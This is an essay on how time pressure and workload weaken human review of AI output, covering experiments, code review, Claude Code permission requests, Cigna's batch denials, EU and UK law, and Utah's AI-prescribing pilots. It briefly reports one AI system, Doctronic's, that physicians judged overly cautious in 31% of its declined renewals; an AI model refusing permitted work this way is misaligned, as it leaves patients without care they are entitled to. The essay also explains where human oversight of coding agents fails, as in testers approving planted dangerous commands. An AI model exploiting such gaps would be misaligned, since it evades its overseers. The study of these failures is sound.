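High stakes give people a reason to spend longer on a decision, but a deadline limits their time. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested both kinds of pressure on the same task. They had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people working alone get right about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. For each of 24 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw the AI system's answer, and then confirmed or changed their own. Haduong and Smith chose reviews on which the AI system was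 right exactly half the time, and did not tell participants how accurate it was.

For a third of the reviews, people earned $0.50 for each correct answer. For another third, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong one. For the rest, they earned the $0.50 only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

With the penalty, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. The penalty raised the difference in pay between a correct and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30, which gave people more reason to make an effort. The extra effort helped little because people can hardly tell a fake review from a real one. Similarly, Swensson's volunteers could not judge very similar rectangles more accurately by looking longer.

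The time limit made people use the advice less well. Haduong and Smith measured how often people with a wrong first answer switched when the AI system was right, and how often people with a correct first answer kept it when the AI system was wrong. Both rates fell significantly under the time limit among people who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. Accuracy fell slightly. One participant said they relied on the AI system's decision in the timed cases and "just went with it".

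The limit can't have forced this on most people. They took about 30 seconds per review without a limit and 20 seconds with one, though they were free to use the other ten. Swaroop and colleagues' timer couldn't stop anyone, yet it roughly halved the time per puzzle for people without advice. A visible clock seems to make people hurry more than they need to.

The stakes created by the penalty were also mild, since nobody's health or job depended on the answer. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues (2023), in which responsibility for the outcome seemed to override logical reasoning and led to worse use of advice. The managers reported how they would behave but were not observed, so the survey can't establish how people use AI advice when a mistake would be serious.

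### Advice that takes long to check

A hurried person can catch a wrong recommendation only if checking it takes less time than they have. Checking was fairly easy in the alien puzzles, because the AI system named the symptom that led to its recommendation. Even so, people could confirm that a second-best medicine would work without noticing a better one. In the face matching task, the photographs were gone before the advice appeared, so people could check it only against their memory. ChatGPT's explanations of the hotel reviews didn't help people check its answers, because it could write an explanation for either answer.

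Language models often give people a piece of work instead of a yes or no, and checking it can take as long as doing it. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded every step each developer took and used a language model to estimate how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The score is the share of steps saved, so a developer who took 100 steps on work that would otherwise have taken 150 would score 0.33.

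Developers given one hour averaged 0.451, and those given four hours averaged 0.308. The one-hour group used the AI tool's output directly, with little change, in 25.6% of their interactions, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group. The one-hour group rejected the output in 15.6% of interactions, and the four-hour group in 22.8%.

The study shows that hurried developers handed over more work, but it did not record which outputs were wrong, so it cannot show whether they also accepted more errors. Padmakumar and colleagues were also testing their score. Earlier studies had led them to expect it to rise under time pressure, and they took the rise as a sign that the score was valid. Because they would have had reason to doubt the score if it had not risen, the result is weaker evidence about time pressure than it would be with an established measure.

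Developers who handed more work to AI tended to remember less about how their program worked, but the correlation was only −0.145. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded 11 developers who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code, but excluding the people who least fit a pattern makes it look stronger. Some of the 11 had used AI to build features they didn't know how to write themselves, and one described planning the work back and forth with the model.

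How long checking takes also depends on the claim being checked. If an AI tool reports that a particular line of the refund code pays twice when the first payment times out, the engineer may be able to confirm it within her minute. She can confirm a report of no faults only by reviewing the whole change, for which she wanted ten minutes.

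## Approving AI output at the pace it arrives

Someone who approves AI output all day usually faces a queue rather than a deadline for each item. Suppose the engineer's team receives 200 AI-written changes a day and she has four hours to review them, an average of 72 seconds each. If the team doubles its output and her hours stay the same, each change gets 36 seconds. At a reading speed of 238 words a minute, she can read about 290 words of each change before the doubling and about 140 after it. If she also needs 12 seconds to open a change and see what it is for, the doubling cuts her checking time per change from 60 seconds to 24.

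She doesn't have to divide her time evenly, though. Suppose nine in ten changes are simple and she can approve each in 20 seconds.

| | 200 changes | 400 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per change | 72 s | 36 s |
| Total time on simple changes | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Time left for each difficult change | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |

Doubling the output cuts her time for each difficult change to a third of what it was, because the simple ones now take up half of her four hours. Even this assumes she can tell within 20 seconds which changes are simple.

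She could also spend ten minutes on each change, but she would then review only 24 a day and leave 176 waiting. Another 200 would arrive the next day, so the backlog would grow until the team added reviewers, produced fewer changes or let some through unread.

Science may face a backlog of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validation as the new bottleneck, because AI agents are about to produce a wave of ideas that somebody has to test. A backlog by itself only delays testing, but accuracy suffers when people check each item less in order to clear it.

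### Does faster approval let more faults through?

Time pressure may lead reviewers to let more faults through. The argument is that checking takes time, so a reviewer with less of it gathers less evidence about each output, and reviewers who are short of evidence tend to accept what the AI system proposes.

Experts may need little time to spot a familiar fault. The fire commanders Klein studied made most of their decisions in under a minute, and an engineer who has often seen a program retry a payment without checking the first attempt can spot that fault in seconds. Establishing that a change has no faults is harder, because a quick look that finds nothing rules out only the faults she knows well. Her quick judgment also depends on feedback, which reviewers don't get if they never hear which approved changes later failed.

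A reviewer with less time may not get less useful evidence either. Swensson's subject E.K. gained nothing by looking longer at his rectangles, and people who are new to fast laboratory tasks tend to decide too slowly. If the engineer learns nothing after the first 30 seconds, cutting her time from 72 seconds to 36 does no harm. This is less likely when the output is long, because a reader takes in a 600-word change a little at a time, while E.K. could see his whole rectangle at once. People who had 30 seconds to read a text instead of 90 read only 16% faster, so a hurried reviewer of a long change will leave much of it unread. Thirty-six seconds is plenty for a one-line command, so if a reviewer misses a fault in one, lack of reading time is probably not the reason.

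A reviewer who is short of evidence could send the output back, so it is less clear why she would accept it. One reason is that approving often takes a click, while rejecting means explaining what is wrong, which she doesn't yet know. In the experiment with alien patients, a timer made people follow poor recommendations more often. Other experiments on AI advice have had mixed results, so time pressure makes people more likely to accept it in some settings but not in others.

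Fluent writing might also make reviewers more likely to accept AI output. People who write in a hurry often leave spelling mistakes or half-finished sentences, which help a reviewer see where to look. A language model can write a wrong passage as smoothly as a right one, which would leave the reviewer with fewer clues. In experiments that fit this idea, people could hardly tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, and some programmers took a repeated pattern in AI-written code as a sign that it was correct. But these experiments didn't compare faults in fluent text with faults in clumsy text. A direct test would put the same fault into polished and rough versions of the same text and give reviewers equal time for each.

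Even if reviewers accept more, accepting may be the right policy when the AI system makes fewer errors than they do. Suppose 10 of the 200 changes are faulty, and the engineer catches six of them but also sends back 19 of the 190 sound ones. Her review produces 23 errors, compared with 10 if she had accepted everything. The review is still worthwhile if a missed fault does more than about three times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is likely for software that issues refunds and doubtful for a draft of an internal email.

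More faults also get through review as output grows, even if reviewers are as accurate as before. In the table below, 5% of changes are faulty, and the share the engineer catches is assumed.

| | Faulty changes | Share caught | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 changes, 72 s each | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 400 changes, 36 s each, same accuracy | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| 400 changes, 36 s each, lower accuracy | 20 | 40% | 12 |

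Faults triple, but half of the increase comes from the larger number of changes. A company that sees more failures after adopting AI tools can't blame hurried review unless it knows that its reviewers are catching a smaller share of faults.

### Permission requests from coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands for a developer, and many ask permission before they act. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes the "approval fatigue" that follows, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

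Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree with it. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Measuring what reviewers miss requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in a test environment. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

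The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected six that the check allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the check alone.

This study is strong evidence that people approve commands they should reject. The faults in these commands were blatant, so reviewers can miss a lot even when faults are neither subtle nor hidden by fluent writing. The study is much weaker evidence about speed. Anthropic does not report how long the testers spent on each request, so we can't tell whether those who took longer caught more.

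The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue or habit, which a longer time limit might not fix. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also were not risking their own projects, which may have made them less careful than ordinary users, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The results also leave out how often the testers and the check rejected harmless commands, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

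Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model judged how much harm each session had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own settings, and people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work. Anthropic was also evaluating its own feature, which it later made the default for most individual and team users. It still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

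Removing the permission requests can lengthen the queue at the next check. At business customers that had adopted the feature, developers using it submitted about 25% more changes for review, according to Anthropic. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of developer who adopts the feature early, not the feature itself. If the engineer's 200 changes became 250, her average review time per change would fall from 72 to 58 seconds.

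### Code review

Reviewers of finished code have already experienced something close to the doubling in the example. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer ended up handling about twice as many changes, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Unless reviewers spent more hours reviewing, their time per change must have fallen by about half.

Reviewers may approve a change without comment because they barely looked at it, or because they read it carefully, found it sound and had nothing to add. As more code passes through automatic reviewers, people may also find fewer obvious faults to comment on. The rise in uncommented approvals is therefore a reason to suspect rubber-stamping, but confirming it would require counting the faults reviewers missed.

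The longer wait before projects merge AI-written changes is not a reliable measure of how long reviewers spend reading them, since a growing queue would lengthen the wait even if reviewers spent less time reading.

A company could test the argument by recording how long reviewers look at each change, as Meta does with its Eyeball Time, and tracking which approved changes fail. Reviewers spend longer on difficult changes, which also fail more often, so a simple comparison might make slow reviews appear to cause failures, just as long thinking appears to cause bad chess moves. To avoid this, the company would have to compare changes of similar difficulty or assign reviewers at random to larger and smaller workloads.

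### Insurance denials signed in seconds

Approvals were much faster in an older case from health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica, an American news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system used by the insurer Cigna. It compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis, and flagged those that didn't match. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

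Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds per case on more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, according to internal documents. That is about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. At 72 seconds per claim, the same denials would have taken 6,000 hours. One doctor denied about 121,000 claims in two months, which would take roughly 40 hours at the average speed and more than a year of full-time work at 72 seconds each.

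Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, which is barely longer than a choice reaction takes. The former executive who developed the system told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to pay routine claims faster. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after patients had received care, so they affected only who paid.

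In this case, accepting the system's output meant refusing a patient's claim. People who accept a machine's output to save time are therefore not necessarily lenient, and who gets harmed depends on the machine's errors.

The short review times don't show how many denials were wrong. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would have revealed few of its mistakes. ProPublica describes one denial in detail. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though nobody could have documented one without a test. An independent doctor then reviewed the records and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

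The second doctor evidently knew what the records contained and still made the same mistake. More time alone would not have corrected it, because the doctor applied the wrong standard. The independent reviewer may have avoided the mistake by applying a different standard, or because they didn't work for Cigna. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and patients persistent enough to win an outside review are hardly typical.

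It is also unclear whether slow review was the alternative to fast signatures. Before Cigna added a test of the nervous system to the list in 2014, it paid every claim for that test without looking at the file, since a full review could cost more than a small claim. It estimated that adding the test would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Fast signatures made it worthwhile to refuse claims that Cigna would otherwise have paid unexamined, so patients with justified claims were better off with no review.

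Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that in spring 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for the denied benefits but let them amend the claims. He allowed some plaintiffs to continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes that decision to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate whether care is needed.

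In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed that May, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The court has not yet decided who is right. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026 and proposed 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to treat the case as a class action.

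### What the law requires of human review

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override the output and being aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The first group's start date had been 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

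Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing. An organisation can't avoid this rule by "fabricating human involvement", according to guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD). The person must have a real influence on the result.

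The UK has written a similar test into its own version of the GDPR. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains what makes human involvement meaningful in its guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, understand the system's limitations, and consider the data behind the decision. The reviewer should do this for every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account.

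The ICO applied the test to employers who use AI tools to score job applicants. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers believed their managers made the decisions, but in practice many managers were unlikely to look at the answers of low-scoring candidates. If a manager only glances at the candidates marked red before rejecting them, the ICO considers this rubber-stamping and treats the rejections as automated decisions. The employer must then either review every candidate properly or provide the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions.

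Neither the AI Act nor the British draft sets a minimum review time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, comes closest to addressing it. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes realistic time for each review, a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight, but it is a voluntary self-assessment and leaves the numbers to each institution. An earlier EDPS report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, however long the person looked at it.

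The British test limits the engineer's main way of saving time. She can approve 180 simple changes in 20 seconds each and spend nine minutes on each of the other 20. A hiring manager with 200 applicants could use the same method, but if "simple" means a low score from the AI tool, the ICO would count the quick rejections as automated. The manager could instead spend 72 seconds on every applicant, but the draft does not specify whether that would be enough.

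## Ways to keep accuracy when time is short

None of these rules sets a review time, so the engineer has to decide how to handle 200 AI-written changes in four hours, which leaves 72 seconds for each. She can check fewer of them, change how she uses AI advice, get better at spotting faults, or change what happens to the ones she never reaches, but each option takes time from something else.

### Checking fewer items for longer

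Suppose the chance that she catches a fault after t seconds is

0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/120))

In an invented example, an inspector catches at most 90% of faults, and every additional 83 seconds of inspection halves the gap between her detection rate and that limit. The curve has the usual shape of a speed–accuracy tradeoff.

If she spends 72 seconds on every change, she catches 41% of the faults. If she picks 50 changes at random and spends 288 seconds on each, she catches 82% of the faults in those 50. But they contain only about a quarter of all the faults, so she catches 20% overall. Reviewing only 50 changes catches more faults only if those 50 contain more than about half of the total.

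This assumes she can start finding faults as soon as she opens a change, but she first has to work out what the change is for and which part of the program it affects. Suppose this takes 60 seconds, during which she can't catch any faults. This delay is like the intercept of the speed–accuracy curve. For 200 changes, the delays add up to three hours and 20 minutes, which leaves 40 minutes for finding faults. For 50 changes, they add up to 50 minutes, which leaves more than three hours.

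| Reading-in time | All 200, 72 s each | Random 100, 144 s each | Random 50, 288 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 31% | 20% |
| 30 s | 27% | 28% | 20% |
| 60 s | 9% | 23% | 19% |

The share the engineer catches by checking every change falls from 41% to 9%, while the share she catches by checking 50 random changes hardly changes. The two shares are equal when she takes about 43 seconds to understand each change. She therefore needs to know how long this takes her before she decides how many to check.

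A reviewer can gain more by shortening the reading-in than by checking only a sample of the changes. If she cuts the reading-in from 60 to 30 seconds and still checks every change, she catches 27% of the faults instead of 9%. She could review changes to the same part of the program together, so that she only has to read in once, or ask for a short statement of what each change should do. An AI-written summary is riskier, because it may describe what the code was meant to do and hide the fault.

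### Sending the risky items first

If she has any idea where the faults are, a random sample is a poor way to find them. With 60 seconds of reading-in, she catches 77% of the faults in any 50 changes she examines. If a ranking by risk puts half of all faults in its top 50, she catches 38% of all faults, twice as many as she would with a random 50. If the top 50 contain only a tenth of the faults, she catches 8%, slightly fewer than she would by glancing at every change.

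A ranking can fail badly if it relies on the wrong measure of risk. A team that ranks code changes by length will put a one-line change to the refund code near the bottom, even though one line is enough to refund every customer twice. Ranking by the AI system's confidence will miss the errors the system is confident about. Programmers and AI agents may also split their work into small changes if those get through review faster.

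The ranking should include the harm a fault would do as well as its likelihood, since a likely spelling mistake matters less than an unlikely double refund. The engineer also needs to check some lower-ranked changes at random, because checking only the riskiest ones would not show her whether the ranking misses faults. For example, she could examine the 40 riskiest changes each day and 10 others chosen at random. Over 20 working days she would check 200 lower-ranked changes, and if 3% of those were faulty, she would expect to catch four or five faults.

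### Making people think before they accept

The engineer can also add a step that interrupts automatic acceptance of an output. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people stop before they commit to a decision.

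In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people give their own answer before seeing an AI system's recommendation, ask to see it, or wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of three forcing designs reduced the bias from AI recommendations. They did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A pause lets people use what they know, so it may not help much if they know too little to judge the case.

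Explanations of an AI system's answer are useful when they make the answer quicker to check. In five studies with 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking took less effort than doing the task. Showing only part of the system's reasoning is a compromise that leaves some of the work to the person. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 474 people, who looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. It concluded that partial explanations can be valuable where overreliance is dangerous.

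In the alien puzzles, making hurried people answer before seeing the advice reduced overreliance on it but added 14 seconds per puzzle. The same delay on each of the engineer's 200 changes would take 47 minutes of her four hours. Scores were nearly the same either way, so the extra step is worthwhile only where following bad advice does more harm than the scores reflected.

Another weakness of a forced wait is that the person may not spend it looking at the item. One way to lose less time is to slow people down only when they are most likely to accept an AI's suggestion without thinking. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), inserting pauses when a user's trust in the AI assistant was high reduced overreliance.

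People find ways around whatever delays them, so it matters how annoying a check is. Some Claude Code users, for example, switch off its permission requests, which then can't catch any mistakes.

### Matching the help to the person

People differ in how readily they follow bad advice, so using the same design for everyone may slow down careful people for the sake of careless ones. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used the alien puzzles again to test whether they could quickly tell the two groups apart. They included probe questions with deliberately wrong recommendations. Two easy probes, which took about six minutes to reach, correctly identified the people who relied too much on the AI 92% of the time.

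In a second experiment with 526 people, each group got the kind of help that had suited it best in earlier data. Overreliers saw the AI system's advice immediately when the system was certain and got none when it was uncertain. The others nearly always saw the advice immediately, whether or not the system was certain. The table shows how far people's average score was above or below the AI system's and how long they took per puzzle.

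| Kind of help | Overreliers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person | +0.03 (32.5 s) | +0.05 (50.6 s) |
| Matched to the other group | −0.03 (37.5 s) | +0.08 (39.8 s) |
| Advice always shown at once | −0.03 (31.0 s) | +0.09 (43.5 s) |
| Random mix | −0.10 (39.1 s) | +0.09 (48.6 s) |

Matched help made overreliers significantly more accurate than any other kind of help did. It gave no significant gain across all participants, and it made participants who were not overreliers slower than if they had always seen the advice immediately.

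The careful group answered about 11 seconds faster with the help designed for overreliers than with the help designed for them, and at least as accurately. The results suggest simply withholding uncertain advice from everyone. But in this experiment the AI system counted as uncertain exactly when it recommended the wrong medicine, so withholding uncertain advice removed all the wrong advice. The rule would protect people less well if the AI system were sometimes sure and wrong.

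A program can also learn which kind of help to give. According to Harvard's engineering school, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran two experiments in which 316 and 964 people chose exercises for fictitious patients. For each choice, the program selected a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer. When the program was set to optimize accuracy, people made significantly better choices than those who always got a recommendation with an explanation.

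Probe questions are useful even if everybody gets the same help. Airports use something similar in baggage screening. If the engineer's team slipped a few changes with known faults into her queue, it could measure what share she catches and how long she needs. Those measurements could replace the invented curve in the sampling example. The probes would take some of her time, and the team would have to make sure none reached the live program.

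### Training on realistic cases

Training can help a person gather better evidence each second, but it depends on feedback, which code reviewers may not get. A team could provide feedback by having reviewers judge old code changes whose outcomes it already knows.

Such practice only has to help a little to make up for the time it takes. If the engineer spends half an hour a week on it out of 20 hours of reviewing, she loses 2.5% of her reviewing time. In the first version of the sampling example, with no reading-in, she makes up that time if practice cuts the 120 seconds in the formula to 117.

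The cases should include wrong AI advice. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, everyone had ten minutes of mixed help that included deliberate errors, and the more careful half then followed wrong recommendations 22% of the time. In the second experiment, careful people who moved to matched help after two probes followed wrong recommendations 41% of the time, against 18% for those who kept a random mix. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the longer mixed experience had taught people to check the advice. They explored this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

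Training cases also need a realistic rate of faults. If half of the practice changes are faulty, reviewers see plenty of faults but learn to expect them far too often, as the Vincennes crew may have learned from exercises to expect attackers. If only 5% are faulty, reviewers see an average of one fault in every 20 practice changes. A team could use many faulty cases to teach what faults look like, then tell reviewers the true rate or have them practice at that rate.

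### What happens when time runs out

Some items may still be waiting for review at the end of the day, however well the engineer reviews. If the system approves them automatically, every fault in them gets through. Making "not approved" the default blocks those faults and takes no reviewing time or skill, but somebody has to wait for the sound items.

Suppose a reviewer checks 50 of 200 changes and 5% are faulty. The 150 she doesn't check contain about seven or eight faulty changes and 142 sound ones. Since there are 19 sound changes for each faulty one, holding all 150 is right if a missed fault does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless delay, which is plausible for refunds. But the held changes add to the backlog. If it keeps growing, managers will press her to clear it, and she may approve changes unread to avoid holding them up. Faulty changes will then get through, and her unread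 approvals will look the same in the records as real ones.

A default of "not approved" is also safe only where doing nothing does little harm. At Cigna, the fast answer was already a refusal, so this default would not have helped patients. A doctor who has to approve an urgent treatment can do harm by letting the time run out.

### Utah's staged review

A pilot in Utah combines several of these remedies. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began letting an AI system issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne, chosen from preapproved skin treatments. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). For roughly the next 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and physicians review the cases afterwards, according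 to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

After that, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes this review as weekly, while ABC News quotes the company saying a physician will check 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move from one stage to the next, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

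The chance of finding a problem by reviewing this many cases depends on how common the problem is. The table gives the chance that reviewers find at least one example, assuming they recognise any they see. For the last stage, it assumes 500 prescriptions a month and a 10% sample.

| Cases reviewed | Problem in 1 case in 100 | Problem in 1 case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (first stage) | 63% | 10% |
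| 500 (second stage) | 99% | 39% |
| 50 (one month's sample) | 39% | 5% |

The pilot will probably show whether the system often picks the wrong cream, but it could easily miss a rare harm. Even if none of the 500 second-stage patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 170 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Some harms also take time to appear. The second stage lasts at least eight weeks, and a skin cancer that the system mistook for acne could take longer than that to be discovered.

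One hundred cases are too few to measure agreement precisely. If physicians would agree with a system 92% of the time in the long run, it still has an 18% chance of reaching the 95% target in the first stage, while a system with a long-run rate of exactly 95% has a 38% chance of falling short. With 500 cases, the 92% system would pass less than 1% of the time. Physicians can also agree with the AI system when it is wrong. They may accept its choice because they saw it before forming their own, and two physicians who both start from that choice can make the same error.

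Utah's earlier pilot shows how much depends on the way the company counts agreement. In that pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended in the first five months. When the first physician asked for more information, a second looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The system would meet a 95% target only by the second figure.

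Full review also caught cases where the system was too cautious. When Doctronic's system declined to renew a prescription and passed the case on for clinical reasons, physicians judged it overly cautious 31% of the time. Reviewing only issued prescriptions would have missed those cases. The reviewers were the company's own physicians and the sample was small, so the state has started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

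The consumer group Public Citizen objects to staged review itself. Before the acne pilot began, it warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" under such schemes. A monthly sample may be enough for acne creams, since most mistakes are mild and patients can stop the treatment. Nolla is also exploring birth control, where some possible harms are more serious and rare enough that a 10% sample could miss them for months.
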